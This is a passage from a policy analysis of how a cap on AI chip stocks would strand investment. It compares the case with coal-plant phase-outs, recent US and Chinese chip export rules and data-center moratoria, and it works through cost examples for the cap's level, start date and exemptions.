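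In this invented example, either expectation can come true. In Kalkuhl and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on lobbying by the owners of land and fossil resources, while lobbying by energy companies makes no difference. This is probably because energy companies compete. They keep building until new plants earn only enough to cover their costs, so a policy they foresee doesn't make them much richer or poorer. Nobody can build more land or oil fields, so their owners keep the extra income. In *Landowners play a decisive role in the success of climate policy*, a press release from the Potsdam climate institute PIK, Edenhofer explains that wind, solar and bioenergy raise rents because they need a lot of land. He thinks landowners could help climate policy succeed.

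If the same logic holds for AI, neoclouds may matter less than their losses suggest. They compete with one another, and CoreWeave earns little on its capital. Nvidia has gross margins above 70 percent because competitors can't quickly copy what it sells, so it is closer to an oil owner. The large cloud companies resemble the landowners, because a cap would make their installed chips scarce. The main contest would then be between Nvidia and its biggest customers. This is only a suggestion from a model of another industry, and the large cloud companies also want to grow.

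### When investors guess wrong

Real investors are often surprised, especially by elections. *Climate Policies, Investments, and the Role of Elections* (Hagen and Kollenbach, 2025) models two parties, one for an older generation that owns the existing power plants and one for a younger generation that is investing in new ones. If everyone knows who will win, the tax is again either zero or prohibitive. If the result is uncertain, companies build for the tax they expect on average. Some fossil-fuel plants are stranded if the higher-tax party unexpectedly wins and green energy subsidies have been low.

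Suppose a data center will earn $2 billion more than it cost if there is no cap and lose $4 billion if there is one. Building it makes sense if the chance of a cap is below one-third. At 20 percent, the expected gain is $0.8 billion (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4). If every company makes the same calculation, they all build. A cap that looked unlikely would then strand all of their sites, and the government would have to deal with the losses even though building may have been a reasonable decision.

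In Hagen and Kollenbach's model, a government can reduce this risk by subsidizing green power plants. The subsidy changes what the next government inherits, and therefore which tax that government prefers. Governments that want a chip cap have no similarly obvious alternative to subsidize.

Investors may also expect the government to compensate them for stranded assets. In *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, Sen and von Schickfus (2019) studied German utilities' share prices during the development of a proposal to cut coal power. They found that investors took the risk of stranding into account but expected compensation for it. A company that expects compensation has less reason to stop building, however firmly the government announces its policy.

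MCC's *Climate policy & stranded assets* (2020), a press release from the Berlin institute where Kalkuhl and his coauthors worked, adds that some investors choose a polluting plant knowing that policy will later make it unprofitable, because its early profits cover the later loss. This is especially plausible for chips, since a chip that earns back its price in two years is worth buying even if a cap is certain to arrive in the third. MCC suggests that an institution independent of the government could run climate policy, so that investors would find the policy credible. The executive council in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would consist of governments, so it would lack that independence.

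### Which countries gave up coal

Actual policy only partly supports these models. Many governments have carbon prices that are neither zero nor prohibitive, contrary to the all-or-nothing result. Coal plants have also closed early in countries where their owners lobbied to keep them open.

*Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) compared members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which had promised to phase out ordinary coal power, with other countries. Members mined and burned less coal and had older coal plants. They were also richer and had more transparent and independent governments. The early closures they had pledged would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about 1/150 of what the world's existing coal plants were set to emit.

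The countries that signed had the least to lose, as one would expect if owners' losses hold governments back. But a pledge is easier to make than to carry out, and the comparison can't separate the causes, because rich countries tend to have old plants, money for alternatives and capable governments all at once.

Britain carried out its pledge when it closed its last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, in September 2024. The plant had operated for more than 50 years, so little of the original investment was left to strand. Germany fits the theory less well. Its coal plant at Moorburg, in Hamburg, opened in 2015 and stopped commercial operation about six years later, when its owner accepted a government payment. A young plant can therefore be closed, though doing so may be expensive.

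More recent research suggests that the first closures need not cost much. Campiglio and colleagues (2026) modeled the whole economy using data on individual companies, and found a "dirty tail" of plants with such high emissions that owners could retire them early at low cost. The best policy in their model halves emissions in ten years. Its pace depends mainly on how fast companies can build clean capacity, and less on the cost of stranding old plants. The model calculates what would be best for society, so it doesn't show whether the owners would let a government do it. It also assumes that something can replace the plants, which is much less true of AI chips.

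### Coal plants and data centers compared

Data centers differ from coal plants in ways that affect how hard their owners would fight a cap and who would help them.

| | Coal plants | AI data centers | Effect on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset life | About 40 years | Three to six years for chips, decades for buildings | Weaker, if the cap allows time for chips to wear out |
| Growth | Flat or falling in most rich countries | Very fast | Stronger with each year of delay |
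| Ownership | Utilities, governments and local companies | A few very large companies, plus neoclouds and their lenders | Easier to organize, but divided |
| Substitutes | Gas, nuclear, wind and solar | More efficient software, smaller models | Stronger, because customers also object |
| Public opinion | Often loyal in coal towns | Often hostile near planned sites | Weaker |
| Military interest | Slight | Strong | Stronger |

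Growth in chip purchases largely cancels the advantage of chips' short life. Chips bought today will have worn out by 2032, but their owners will have bought many more by then unless something stops them. Under Colgan and colleagues' theory, those larger holdings would also give the owners more political power. A government that wants a cap should therefore expect weaker opposition now than in three years, even if the loss per chip is the same.

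Ownership is concentrated in half a dozen companies, which can agree on a position far more quickly than hundreds of utilities can and can afford the best lobbyists. But a government can also negotiate with so few companies, and the earlier estimates of scarcity rents suggest that their interests differ.

Whether customers join the owners in resisting a policy depends on what substitutes they have. A household doesn't care whether its electricity comes from coal or wind if the price is similar. But a company that has built its products on AI would face higher prices under a cap and could only partly avoid them. There are many such customers, including hospitals, banks and government departments, and politicians have more sympathy for them than for a neocloud's bondholders.

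Of the differences between coal plants and AI chips, military interest is the one that climate evidence covers least. The US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. A defense ministry that wants more computing power can oppose a cap from inside the government, without lobbying or campaign money. It might support a cap that also bound a rival country, but only if it trusted the inspectors, and coal negotiators seldom had to assure a military that a rival was complying.

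### Campaign money and hostile voters

The AI industry has begun to spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million in commitments. That sum is comparable to what the five largest private oil companies spend on climate lobbying in six months. The group supports candidates who favor light national rules for AI. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law.

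But the industry is divided over regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Donors on both sides have so far been fighting over safety rules and state laws, so their spending doesn't show how they would divide over a chip cap, which would affect Anthropic's own supply of computing power.

Industry support has also failed to win some important votes. Several technology companies wanted a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. The order gave the companies part of what they had failed to get from Congress. Negotiating an international cap would require the president's support, so influence at the White House may matter more than influence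 in Congress.

Voters are a bigger problem for the industry. In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity with Democrats, who won by more than 20 percentage points. The campaign was about power bills, and data centers were a prominent issue. The many local attempts to restrict data centers in 2026 also suggest voter opposition.

Data centers give local people fewer reasons to defend them than coal did. Meta's El Paso campus will employ 300 people once it is finished, compared with 8,000 at the mine and power plants in Bełchatów. Bełchatów's residents also venerate the miners' patron saint, and the city's logo is an "on" button. Construction workers would object to a cap, but most of them will leave when the buildings are done.

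Still, a voter who objects to a data center doesn't necessarily want an international cap. Some would be satisfied if the developer moved to the next county or paid for its own power plant. A cap would also raise the price of AI services that many of the same people use. Local hostility mainly makes it politically easier for a government to let a data center's owner lose money. It is weaker evidence that the government could win a vote on a treaty with China.

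### Who would accept a cap first

If chips follow the pattern of coal, the first countries to accept a cap will be those with few chips to give up. Their promises would achieve little, as the early coal pledges did. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China, where companies have the most to lose from a cap and armed forces have the most interest in keeping the chips. The coal alliance could grow one country at a time because every closed plant reduced emissions, but a chip cap without either of the two largest holders would leave most of the world's AI computing power free to grow.

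The coal record is more reliable for predicting who will resist than whether they will succeed. The likely resisters are owners who invested recently and have no other business, and companies such as Nvidia whose profits depend on continued growth. The record doesn't show how large a loss makes governments give in. Germany closed a six-year-old plant, while many American coal plants were still running at about 40 years old. Coal exits also took place over decades and mostly within single countries, so they can't be used to reliably estimate the odds of a cap that two military rivals would have to impose together within a few years.

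## Learning from rules that have already stranded AI chips and sites

Since January 2025, the United States and China have both restricted AI hardware that companies had already spent money on. These rules affected the same kinds of chips, and many of the same companies, as a stock cap would, so they are a better guide than coal policy to how owners might react to one.

### Fifty thousand chips per country

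The US AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a stock cap. The Biden administration issued it on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, to stop China from getting advanced chips through other countries. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost no advanced chips. Every other country could import about 50,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this limit would double for a country that agreed to align its export controls with Washington's.

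*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the exact limit as 49,901 H100-equivalents. That came to 13,166 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, so one cloud company could use up a country's allowance with a single cluster costing about $1 billion.

The rule limited additions to a country's stock of chips but did not cap the stock itself, because chips already there didn't count. Companies had 120 days before they had to comply, but exports counted from January 1, 2025, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. This early start meant that a company could not rush chips into a country before the deadline without using up the allowance.

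Much larger exemptions surrounded the national limit:

| Buyer | Most it could install in a country with a limit | Counts toward the 50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with small orders | About 1,700 H100-equivalents a year | No |
| Company without special approval | Whatever remained of the 50,000 | Yes |
| Company approved for that country | 320,000 by the end of 2027 | No |
| Company from the US or an ally, approved worldwide | 7 percent of its own AI computing power | No |

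A country with three nationally approved companies could therefore have imported almost a million H100-equivalents on top of its 50,000. How much investment the rule would have stranded depended mostly on which companies got approval.

### The exposed sites in Malaysia

Patel and colleagues tracked about 3 gigawatts of data centers that developers were building in Malaysia over a few years. The law firm Steptoe (2025) estimates that 320,000 H100-equivalents need no more than 0.2 gigawatts. At that rate, Malaysia's national allowance would have used about 31 megawatts, or 1 percent of that capacity. Approved companies would have had to fill the rest, but Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia already brought it close to the 7 percent limit, and Oracle was far above the rule's limits.

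Other buyers would probably have bought the chips. Patel and colleagues thought the rule might barely reduce worldwide shipments, because companies could install chips meant for Malaysia in the United States instead. The rule would therefore have stranded mainly buildings and grid connections, whereas a short worldwide freeze would strand mainly chips.

### What Nvidia and Oracle objected to

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the rule before it came out. Microsoft's opposition is surprising because the rule would have held back foreign competitors that needed approval and left the largest American companies plenty of room. Patel and colleagues call it "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google". A large cloud company may therefore also oppose a cap on AI chips, even one that raises the value of the chips it already has.

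Nvidia argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and said it looked forward to a return to the first Trump administration's policies. It also complained that the rule covered technology found in ordinary gaming computers. This objection was weak because an exemption let companies ship gaming chips freely to countries in the middle group.

Oracle made the argument most relevant to stranded investment. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle executive vice president Glueck (2025) wrote that cloud companies had been building worldwide for twenty years and had already made large investments and commitments to customers. He did not say how much of that investment the rule would wipe out, but claimed that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent. That figure is hard to believe, since most existing and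 planned AI data centers were in the United States and allied countries.

He also asked whether replacing old hardware would count toward the national limits. The answer could greatly change the cost of a cap. In the worked example, banning replacements would raise the loss at a cap of 10 million chips from $171 billion to $288 billion.

After the final rule appeared, Glueck attacked its limits on companies approved worldwide in *America Last?* (2025). Such a company could put at most 7 percent of its computing power in any one country in the middle group and at most 25 percent in the whole group. Glueck divided 25 by 7 and concluded that the rule effectively reduced 143 countries to three and a half, but this is true only if a company uses its full 7 percent in each country. It could also have put 1 percent in each of 25 countries. Glueck also argued that customers who could not get American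 chips would buy Chinese ones, and he asked the government to withdraw the whole rule.

In May 2025, about a week before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The chip companies got what they wanted, but they were not the rule's only opponents. Poland and Israel resented their place in the middle group, and the new president preferred to negotiate country by country. Steptoe expected him to announce large chip deals with companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that same week, deals the rule would have barred. The rule stranded little or nothing because the government never enforced it, though it may have delayed some projects.

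### The rule that replaced it

The administration took 18 months to produce the replacement it had promised. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers used by Chinese AI companies, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reported that Malaysia approved data-center and cloud investments of 123.5 billion ringgit, or about $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. A new rule would affect far more investment than the old one would have.

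The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. It doesn't limit the number of chips in a country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main licensing requirements. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States. They also need a license to send chips to any data center in the world that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s.

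The second demand is a use limit, and it can affect chips already installed. A data center that has rented its chips to a European customer may need a new license to rent them to a Chinese one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Owners had some reason to think this business was safe. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not apply to providing computing power, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

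The rule gives projects under way only a short transition. Shipments already en route may proceed under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud has borrowed $800 million for chips and rents all of them to a Chinese AI company. If the neocloud gets no license, it has to find another customer by February. The chips still work and demand is strong, so it may lose only a few months' rent. A neocloud waiting for its chips is worse off, because it may never receive them and still has to pay for the building.

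Nobody knows how many Malaysian companies are in this position. The trade ministry does not yet have details of data centers' Chinese customers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) explains that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, and that companies that only rent out space may not know who uses the chips. In November, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data-center projects were operating.

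Builders seem fairly safe because most of their clients are American cloud companies. An analyst at RHB, a Malaysian bank, expects chip orders for sites under construction to stay largely intact for six to twelve months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). American companies could also take over space that Chinese customers leave, which Microsoft had almost no room to do under the Diffusion Rule. The newer curbs' exemption for American companies thus raises the salvage value of Malaysian buildings and spares the companies best placed to fight the curbs in Washington.

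The others hurt by the rule have protested little. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021, but its trade minister told operators to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns* (Moroses, 2026) reports that China objected that the rule broke an understanding between the US and Chinese leaders. The rule was still in force in early December, but that is too soon to tell whether it will last.

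### Nvidia's H20 write-down

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China under earlier export controls. In January 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia kept raising its H20 production targets. On April 9, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The requirement applied at once, so Nvidia had no customers for the finished chips and parts it held or for those it had on order from suppliers.

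Nvidia first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The charge it reported in May was $4.5 billion, because it had found other uses for some of the materials. This is probably the clearest measurement of stranded investment in AI chips, since it covers unsold stock and purchase commitments but not lost profit. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. These lost sales total $10.5 billion, more than twice the charge, so using them as the cost of the rule would overstate the loss of money already committed.

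Nvidia could easily absorb the charge, which was about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, and it still made a profit of almost $19 billion. It lobbied for permission to resume sales, and in July it said the U.S. government had promised to grant licenses. In August the government agreed to grant them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold none to customers in China that quarter. It sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere, which allowed it to reverse $180 million of the charge.

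The U.S. government kept the license requirement but stopped using it as a ban. Nvidia won this concession within four months, but it was worth little once China had turned against the chip. A company that loses money because of a cap agreed by two countries could face the same problem if it persuades only one of them to relent.

### China's order to remove foreign chips

In November 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more. The authorities would decide on projects further along case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who did not make clear whether the order applied nationwide. Some projects stopped before construction began, including one in a northwestern province that had planned to use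 Nvidia chips.

The order's cost is unknown because the authorities published neither its text nor any figures. The loss was probably far smaller than the more than $100 billion of state funding that AI data centers in China had drawn since 2021, because that total includes finished projects and spending on buildings, which the order left in place. Builders usually install chips near the end, so a site less than 30 percent complete would have had few to remove. Owners could also put Chinese chips in the same building, although they would have to adapt their software and might get less computing power for their money.

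A project that was 29 percent complete had to give up its foreign chips, while one that was 31 percent complete might keep them. The order therefore treated projects roughly according to how much their owners had already spent, and exemptions from a cap could do the same.

The most powerful loser was Nvidia, a foreign company that had already lost nearly all its sales of advanced chips in China. The data centers' owners depended on state money, so they could not easily object in public. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei gained customers. Few governments that wanted a chip cap would face such weak opponents or have such obvious domestic winners.

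### American limits on construction

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the harms of AI. Congress has not adopted the bill, so it has not stranded any chips or sites.

The bill's critics argue that a halt in one country would send data centers abroad and help China catch up. There is some support for the first claim. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect Malaysia to benefit if American cloud companies that face restrictions at home build overseas. Patel and colleagues also noted that U.S. electricity shortages had encouraged developers elsewhere to plan huge campuses, including a 4.75-gigawatt one in Brazil. But planned campuses may not find customers, and American companies could still own the data centers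 that moved to Malaysia or Brazil.

How much investment a moratorium would strand depends on what counts as new. In the earlier example, a country has 15 gigawatts under construction and 10 gigawatts under contract. If the moratorium applies only to sites where work has not begun, owners would lose deposits and cancellation fees on the 10 gigawatts. If it also halts construction at existing sites, it would affect the other 15 gigawatts, which would cost $750 billion to complete. Owners have not yet spent all of that, but they would still lose far more than in the first case.

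States and towns have used narrower measures. Texas paused grid approvals for data centers in August 2026. Such a pause mainly affects developers still waiting for a connection. A developer who has spent $200 million on a site, all borrowed at 10 percent annual interest, would pay $10 million in interest during a six-month delay, but the site keeps most of its value if the approvals resume. A longer pause could do more damage by making the developer miss a deadline and lose its tenant.

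Local bans usually stop new applications and leave existing data centers alone. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025 after residents opposed a large project, whose developer withdrew. Such a ban mostly strands planning costs and land bought for the project, and the developer can try another town. Each ban costs the industry little, so large companies have less reason to fight it than they would a national limit. Residents who dislike a nearby site are also well organized.

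### Comparing the losses and the outcomes

The size of the loss does not explain which rules survived:

| Rule | Loss of money already spent | Main opponents | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Little or none | Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and some friendly governments | Abandoned after four months, repealed after 22 |
| H20 license requirement | $4.5 billion, partly recovered | Nvidia | Government agreed to grant licenses after four months |
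| China's removal order | Unknown | Little public opposition | No public withdrawal |
| US licensing rule of November 2026 | Unknown | Chinese government | In force |
| US moratorium bill | None | Critics who fear losing ground to China | Not adopted |
| Texas pause and local bans | Mostly planning and delay costs | Developers | Often temporary |

The Diffusion Rule failed despite stranding almost nothing, while the H20 requirement cost Nvidia billions before the government relented. One possible reason for the difference is that opponents of the Diffusion Rule had 120 days to lobby before anyone had to comply, whereas Nvidia lost its H20 customers the day it learned of the requirement. But the president also changed after the Diffusion Rule was issued, so these two cases can't show how much the notice period mattered.

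How well the losers organize seems to matter more than how much they lose. The Diffusion Rule threatened both large American companies and allied governments. The November 2026 rule spared American cloud companies, and most of its likely losers are in Southeast Asia and China. It also came out days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China. Nvidia was in a poor position to lobby against a rule meant to stop such diversion.

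The 18-month delay had other causes too, so it was not necessarily a victory for the chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a struggle between the Treasury and the Commerce Department, and a Democratic victory in the midterm elections amid growing anger about data centers. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions to protect relations with China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*.

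None of these rules was a mutual cap, in which each government restrains its own companies in return for restraint by the other. The American export rules were meant to keep China behind. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, including an end to licenses for Nvidia's stronger H200 chip, would raise the US lead in computing power over China from six times to twelve times in 2027. China's order was meant to make it less dependent on American chips. No government has yet had to defend a mutual cap against its own industry.

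The failure of the Diffusion Rule therefore doesn't show that owners would defeat a mutual cap. Oracle's main political argument was that China would supply the customers American companies had to turn away. That argument would be much weaker if China had also accepted a limit that inspectors could check. Opponents would then probably argue that China was cheating, and none of these cases shows how persuasive that would be. The survival of the H20 requirement is equally poor evidence that a cap would last, because Nvidia could still sell its other chips almost everywhere else.

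Those other markets also limited the losses. Nvidia sold $650 million of H20s outside China, Malaysian landlords can look for American tenants, and a developer turned away by one town can apply to another. A worldwide cap would remove most of these options at once, so owners would recover a smaller share of their spending than in any of these cases.

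## Choosing the cap's level, start date and exemptions

A cap's cost depends heavily on when a government announces it and which sites it exempts. In the worked example, a cap of 12 million H100-equivalents strands $99 billion of investment if the government announces it today, but nearly three times as much if it waits a year. The choices also affect one another, since every exemption raises the cap's level in practice, and a long notice period gives companies time to qualify for exemptions.

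### Four possible levels

The country in the example has 10 million H100-equivalents installed. Suppose the chips planned for year 1 will go into sites under construction and those for year 2 into sites under contract. The year-3 projects are little more than announcements, though developers have spent some money on land and deposits. The government could cap the stock at the installed chips, include the chips planned for sites under construction, or include those for contracted sites too. It could also limit yearly growth, to 20 percent for example.

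| Limit | Stock after 3 years (millions) | Stock after 10 years (millions) | Stranded before salvage | Delay given up, compared with a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed stock (a freeze) | 10 | 10 | $171 billion | None |
| Installed and under construction | 12 | 12 | $99 billion | 2 months |
| Installed, under construction and contracted | 16 | 16 | $27 billion | 5 months |
| Growth of 20 percent a year | 17 | 62 | $43 billion | 6 months by year 3, 20 by year 10 |

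The last column converts chip numbers into time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train an AI to a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. At that rate, 10 million chips could do about two months from now what takes 12 million today, so setting the cap at 12 million instead of 10 million gives up about two months of delay.

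Exempting the sites under construction saves $72 billion, or $36 billion for each month of delay given up. Exempting the contracted sites as well saves another $72 billion but gives up three more months, which is only about $23 billion a month. Raising the cap to 22 million, so that nobody loses anything, would save just $8 billion for each month given up. A government that values a month of delay at $30 billion should therefore exempt only the sites under construction.

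This conversion is rough, and it assumes that research continues. If the agreement also stopped research, the harm from the extra chips would go beyond the loss of a few months, because anyone who broke the agreement could use them for as long as it lasted. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, quotes that group's estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that took a year with 10 million chips would take less than nine months with 16 million.

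The growth limit strands more investment than the cap of 16 million chips and permits almost four times as many chips after ten years. This is because it blocks about 1.6 million of the chips planned for year 2, on which owners have already sunk 40 percent of the cost, but allows additions after year 3, on which nobody has yet spent anything. A government can strand less investment and limit the stock more tightly by letting it rise to the level companies have committed to and then holding it there. Investors would still prefer the growth limit because it lets them keep expanding.

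Plan A lets chip stocks grow much faster than that. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year, but they mention it alongside GDP growth figures, so it probably applies to the economy rather than to chip stocks. According to a supplement that Forethought quotes, computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. Hardly any investor planning a data center today would lose money under such a limit.

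The cap's level also determines how many chips each country has relative to the other. A freeze leaves country A with 10 million chips and country B with 4 million. If both exempt sites under construction or under contract, A ends up with 16 million and B with 6 million, so the gap widens from 6 million to 10 million. B loses little money under this exemption but may refuse it for military reasons. In Plan A, the American share of the world's computing power falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent in 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent. China would therefore have much more reason to sign Plan A than a freeze.

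Governments have sometimes set limits below what they already had. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up more than four thousand nuclear warheads. But those governments owned the weapons, and no lender expected them to earn back their cost.

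### What a year's delay costs

Suppose the government negotiates in secret for a year before it announces the 12-million cap. Companies have kept building, so the stock has reached 12 million. They plan to add 6, 8 and 10 million chips over the next three years, and the sunk shares have rolled forward, so that owners have again sunk 80, 40 and 10 percent of the cost. The cap lets them replace the 2 million chips they retire each year and blocks the other 4, 6 and 8 million. The loss before salvage is

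$45 billion × (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.4 + 8 × 0.1) = $288 billion

| Announcement of the 12-million cap | Stock at that time (millions) | Blocked over the next three years (millions) | Stranded before salvage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 0, 4, 6 | $99 billion |
| After one year | 12 | 4, 6, 8 | $288 billion |
| After two years | 16 | 8, 10, 10 | $513 billion |

In the last row's scenario, companies plan to add 12 million chips in year 5. By then the stock is above the cap, so owners may keep their chips running but can't add any for two years, until retirements bring the total down to 12 million.

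A government that waited a year could instead keep the loss at $99 billion by raising the cap to 18.5 million. Lobbyists who can't defeat a cap therefore have good reason to try to delay it.

The extra $189 billion results from announcing the cap late, and a later start date need not add to the loss. If the government announced the cap today to take effect in a year, and companies believed it and stopped work on the blocked projects, the loss would still be $99 billion. The stock will not exceed 12 million in year 1 anyway.

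If governments can't announce the cap's level until they have agreed on it, they could begin their talks with a standstill, during which nobody starts a new site or spends more on the year-2 and year-3 projects. Owners have sunk $144 billion in those projects. At 8 percent interest, a year's standstill would cost them about $12 billion, plus a year's income from the chips. They would lose this even if the talks failed, so they would probably oppose a standstill too.

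The example assumes that companies keep expanding their plans. In a slump they would start few new sites, so a year's delay would add much less to the loss. Lenders were already avoiding projects far from completion in late 2026. A slump might therefore be the cheapest time to announce a cap, but politicians would also be most afraid of frightening investors then.

### The rush to build before a rule

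Companies that know a cap is coming may build faster to install their chips before it starts. In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a similar problem in climate policy, which he called the *green paradox*. Owners of coal and oil who expect strict limits later have a reason to sell more now, so announcing a climate policy can increase emissions before it takes effect.

The evidence for this effect is mixed. *Should we be worried about the green paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2014) studied the US limits on sulfur pollution that Congress passed in 1990 and that took effect in 1995. Coal prices fell between those years, as Sinn's theory predicts, but power plants did not burn more high-sulfur coal. Buyers of equipment have reacted more strongly. American trucking companies bought a record number of heavy trucks in 2006, just before stricter and more expensive emission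 standards took effect, and sales fell by almost half in 2007. A slowing economy probably caused part of that fall.

Accelerators are more like trucks than coal, because a company can order next year's chips early. Under a freeze, the neocloud with the half-built site for 100,000 H100s would lose $1.7 billion after salvage, plus $2 billion in missed profit. It would therefore be worth spending up to $3.7 billion extra to finish before the freeze, and even more if the freeze raised rents. Speed is valuable even without a cap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that a company should be willing to pay at least double US power prices to open a data center one year sooner.

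However, the industry may not be able to build much faster, because memory and grid connections are already scarce. A worldwide rush would therefore mostly raise prices and move chips to whoever could install them soonest. A rush in one country could be much larger, because its companies could outbid foreign buyers.

Chinese companies have probably rushed to buy chips ahead of American export controls at least twice. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $4 billion of the chips were due in 2024, but the United States banned sales of the model they had ordered in October 2023. In early 2025, according to The Information, Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in three months, shortly before the United States began requiring a license to export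 them. DeepSeek had also just released a popular model that increased demand for chips, so fear of new controls can't explain all of those orders.

A government could look for signs that buyers are rushing to get chips before the cap starts. Buyers would ask for delivery before the start date, order less for afterward, and pay more for immediate delivery. Chips would also pile up in storage because the data centers were not ready. Large orders alone would be weak evidence of a rush, since Nvidia's orders to its suppliers more than tripled in the six months to October 2026, when no government was proposing a cap.

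In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) warned that a government that knew inspectors would collect its chips in a year might set up a hidden data center first. This is a problem for the staged approach that he and his MIRI colleagues recommend, which begins with transparency measures and adds restrictions later. The early stages would reveal where the chips are, but they would also give governments notice of the coming restrictions.

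Setting the cap at a fixed number removes part of the incentive to rush to install chips before the start date. If the cap equals whatever is installed on that date, every chip installed early raises it. A rush can't raise a cap fixed at 12 million chips, though companies will still compete for shares of the 12 million. To stop that competition, the government has to base each company's share on the chips it had installed on a date that has already passed.

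### Which unfinished sites to exempt

The Washington Naval Treaty shows how negotiators have dealt with half-built assets under an arms limit. The American delegation proposed to scrap nearly all the large warships under construction. Japan had commissioned its new battleship *Mutsu* less than three weeks before the conference opened, and insisted that the ship was finished and should be exempt. The others gave in, but in return the United States completed two more battleships and Britain built two new ones, so the dispute over one ship raised the limit for everyone. The US Navy had to give up another battleship, the *Washington*, when it was about three-quarters complete, but it recovered some of its investment in other ships by converting two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers.

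A *completion threshold* exempts sites past a certain stage. China's 30 percent rule for foreign chips applied the same idea in reverse. In the example, a threshold of 50 percent of the cost would exempt the year-1 sites, and a 30 percent threshold would also exempt the year-2 sites. Measuring construction, which inspectors can see, is safer than measuring spending. Chips and servers make up about three-quarters of a data center's cost, so a developer with an empty field could pass a 50 percent spending threshold by paying for its chips in advance.

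Any threshold gives owners just below it a reason to spend. Suppose a $10 billion site is 48 percent complete when the government announces a 50 percent threshold. The owner can save the whole project by spending another $200 million. Measuring completion as of a past date prevents this, and dated satellite photographs would make it hard to lie about progress.

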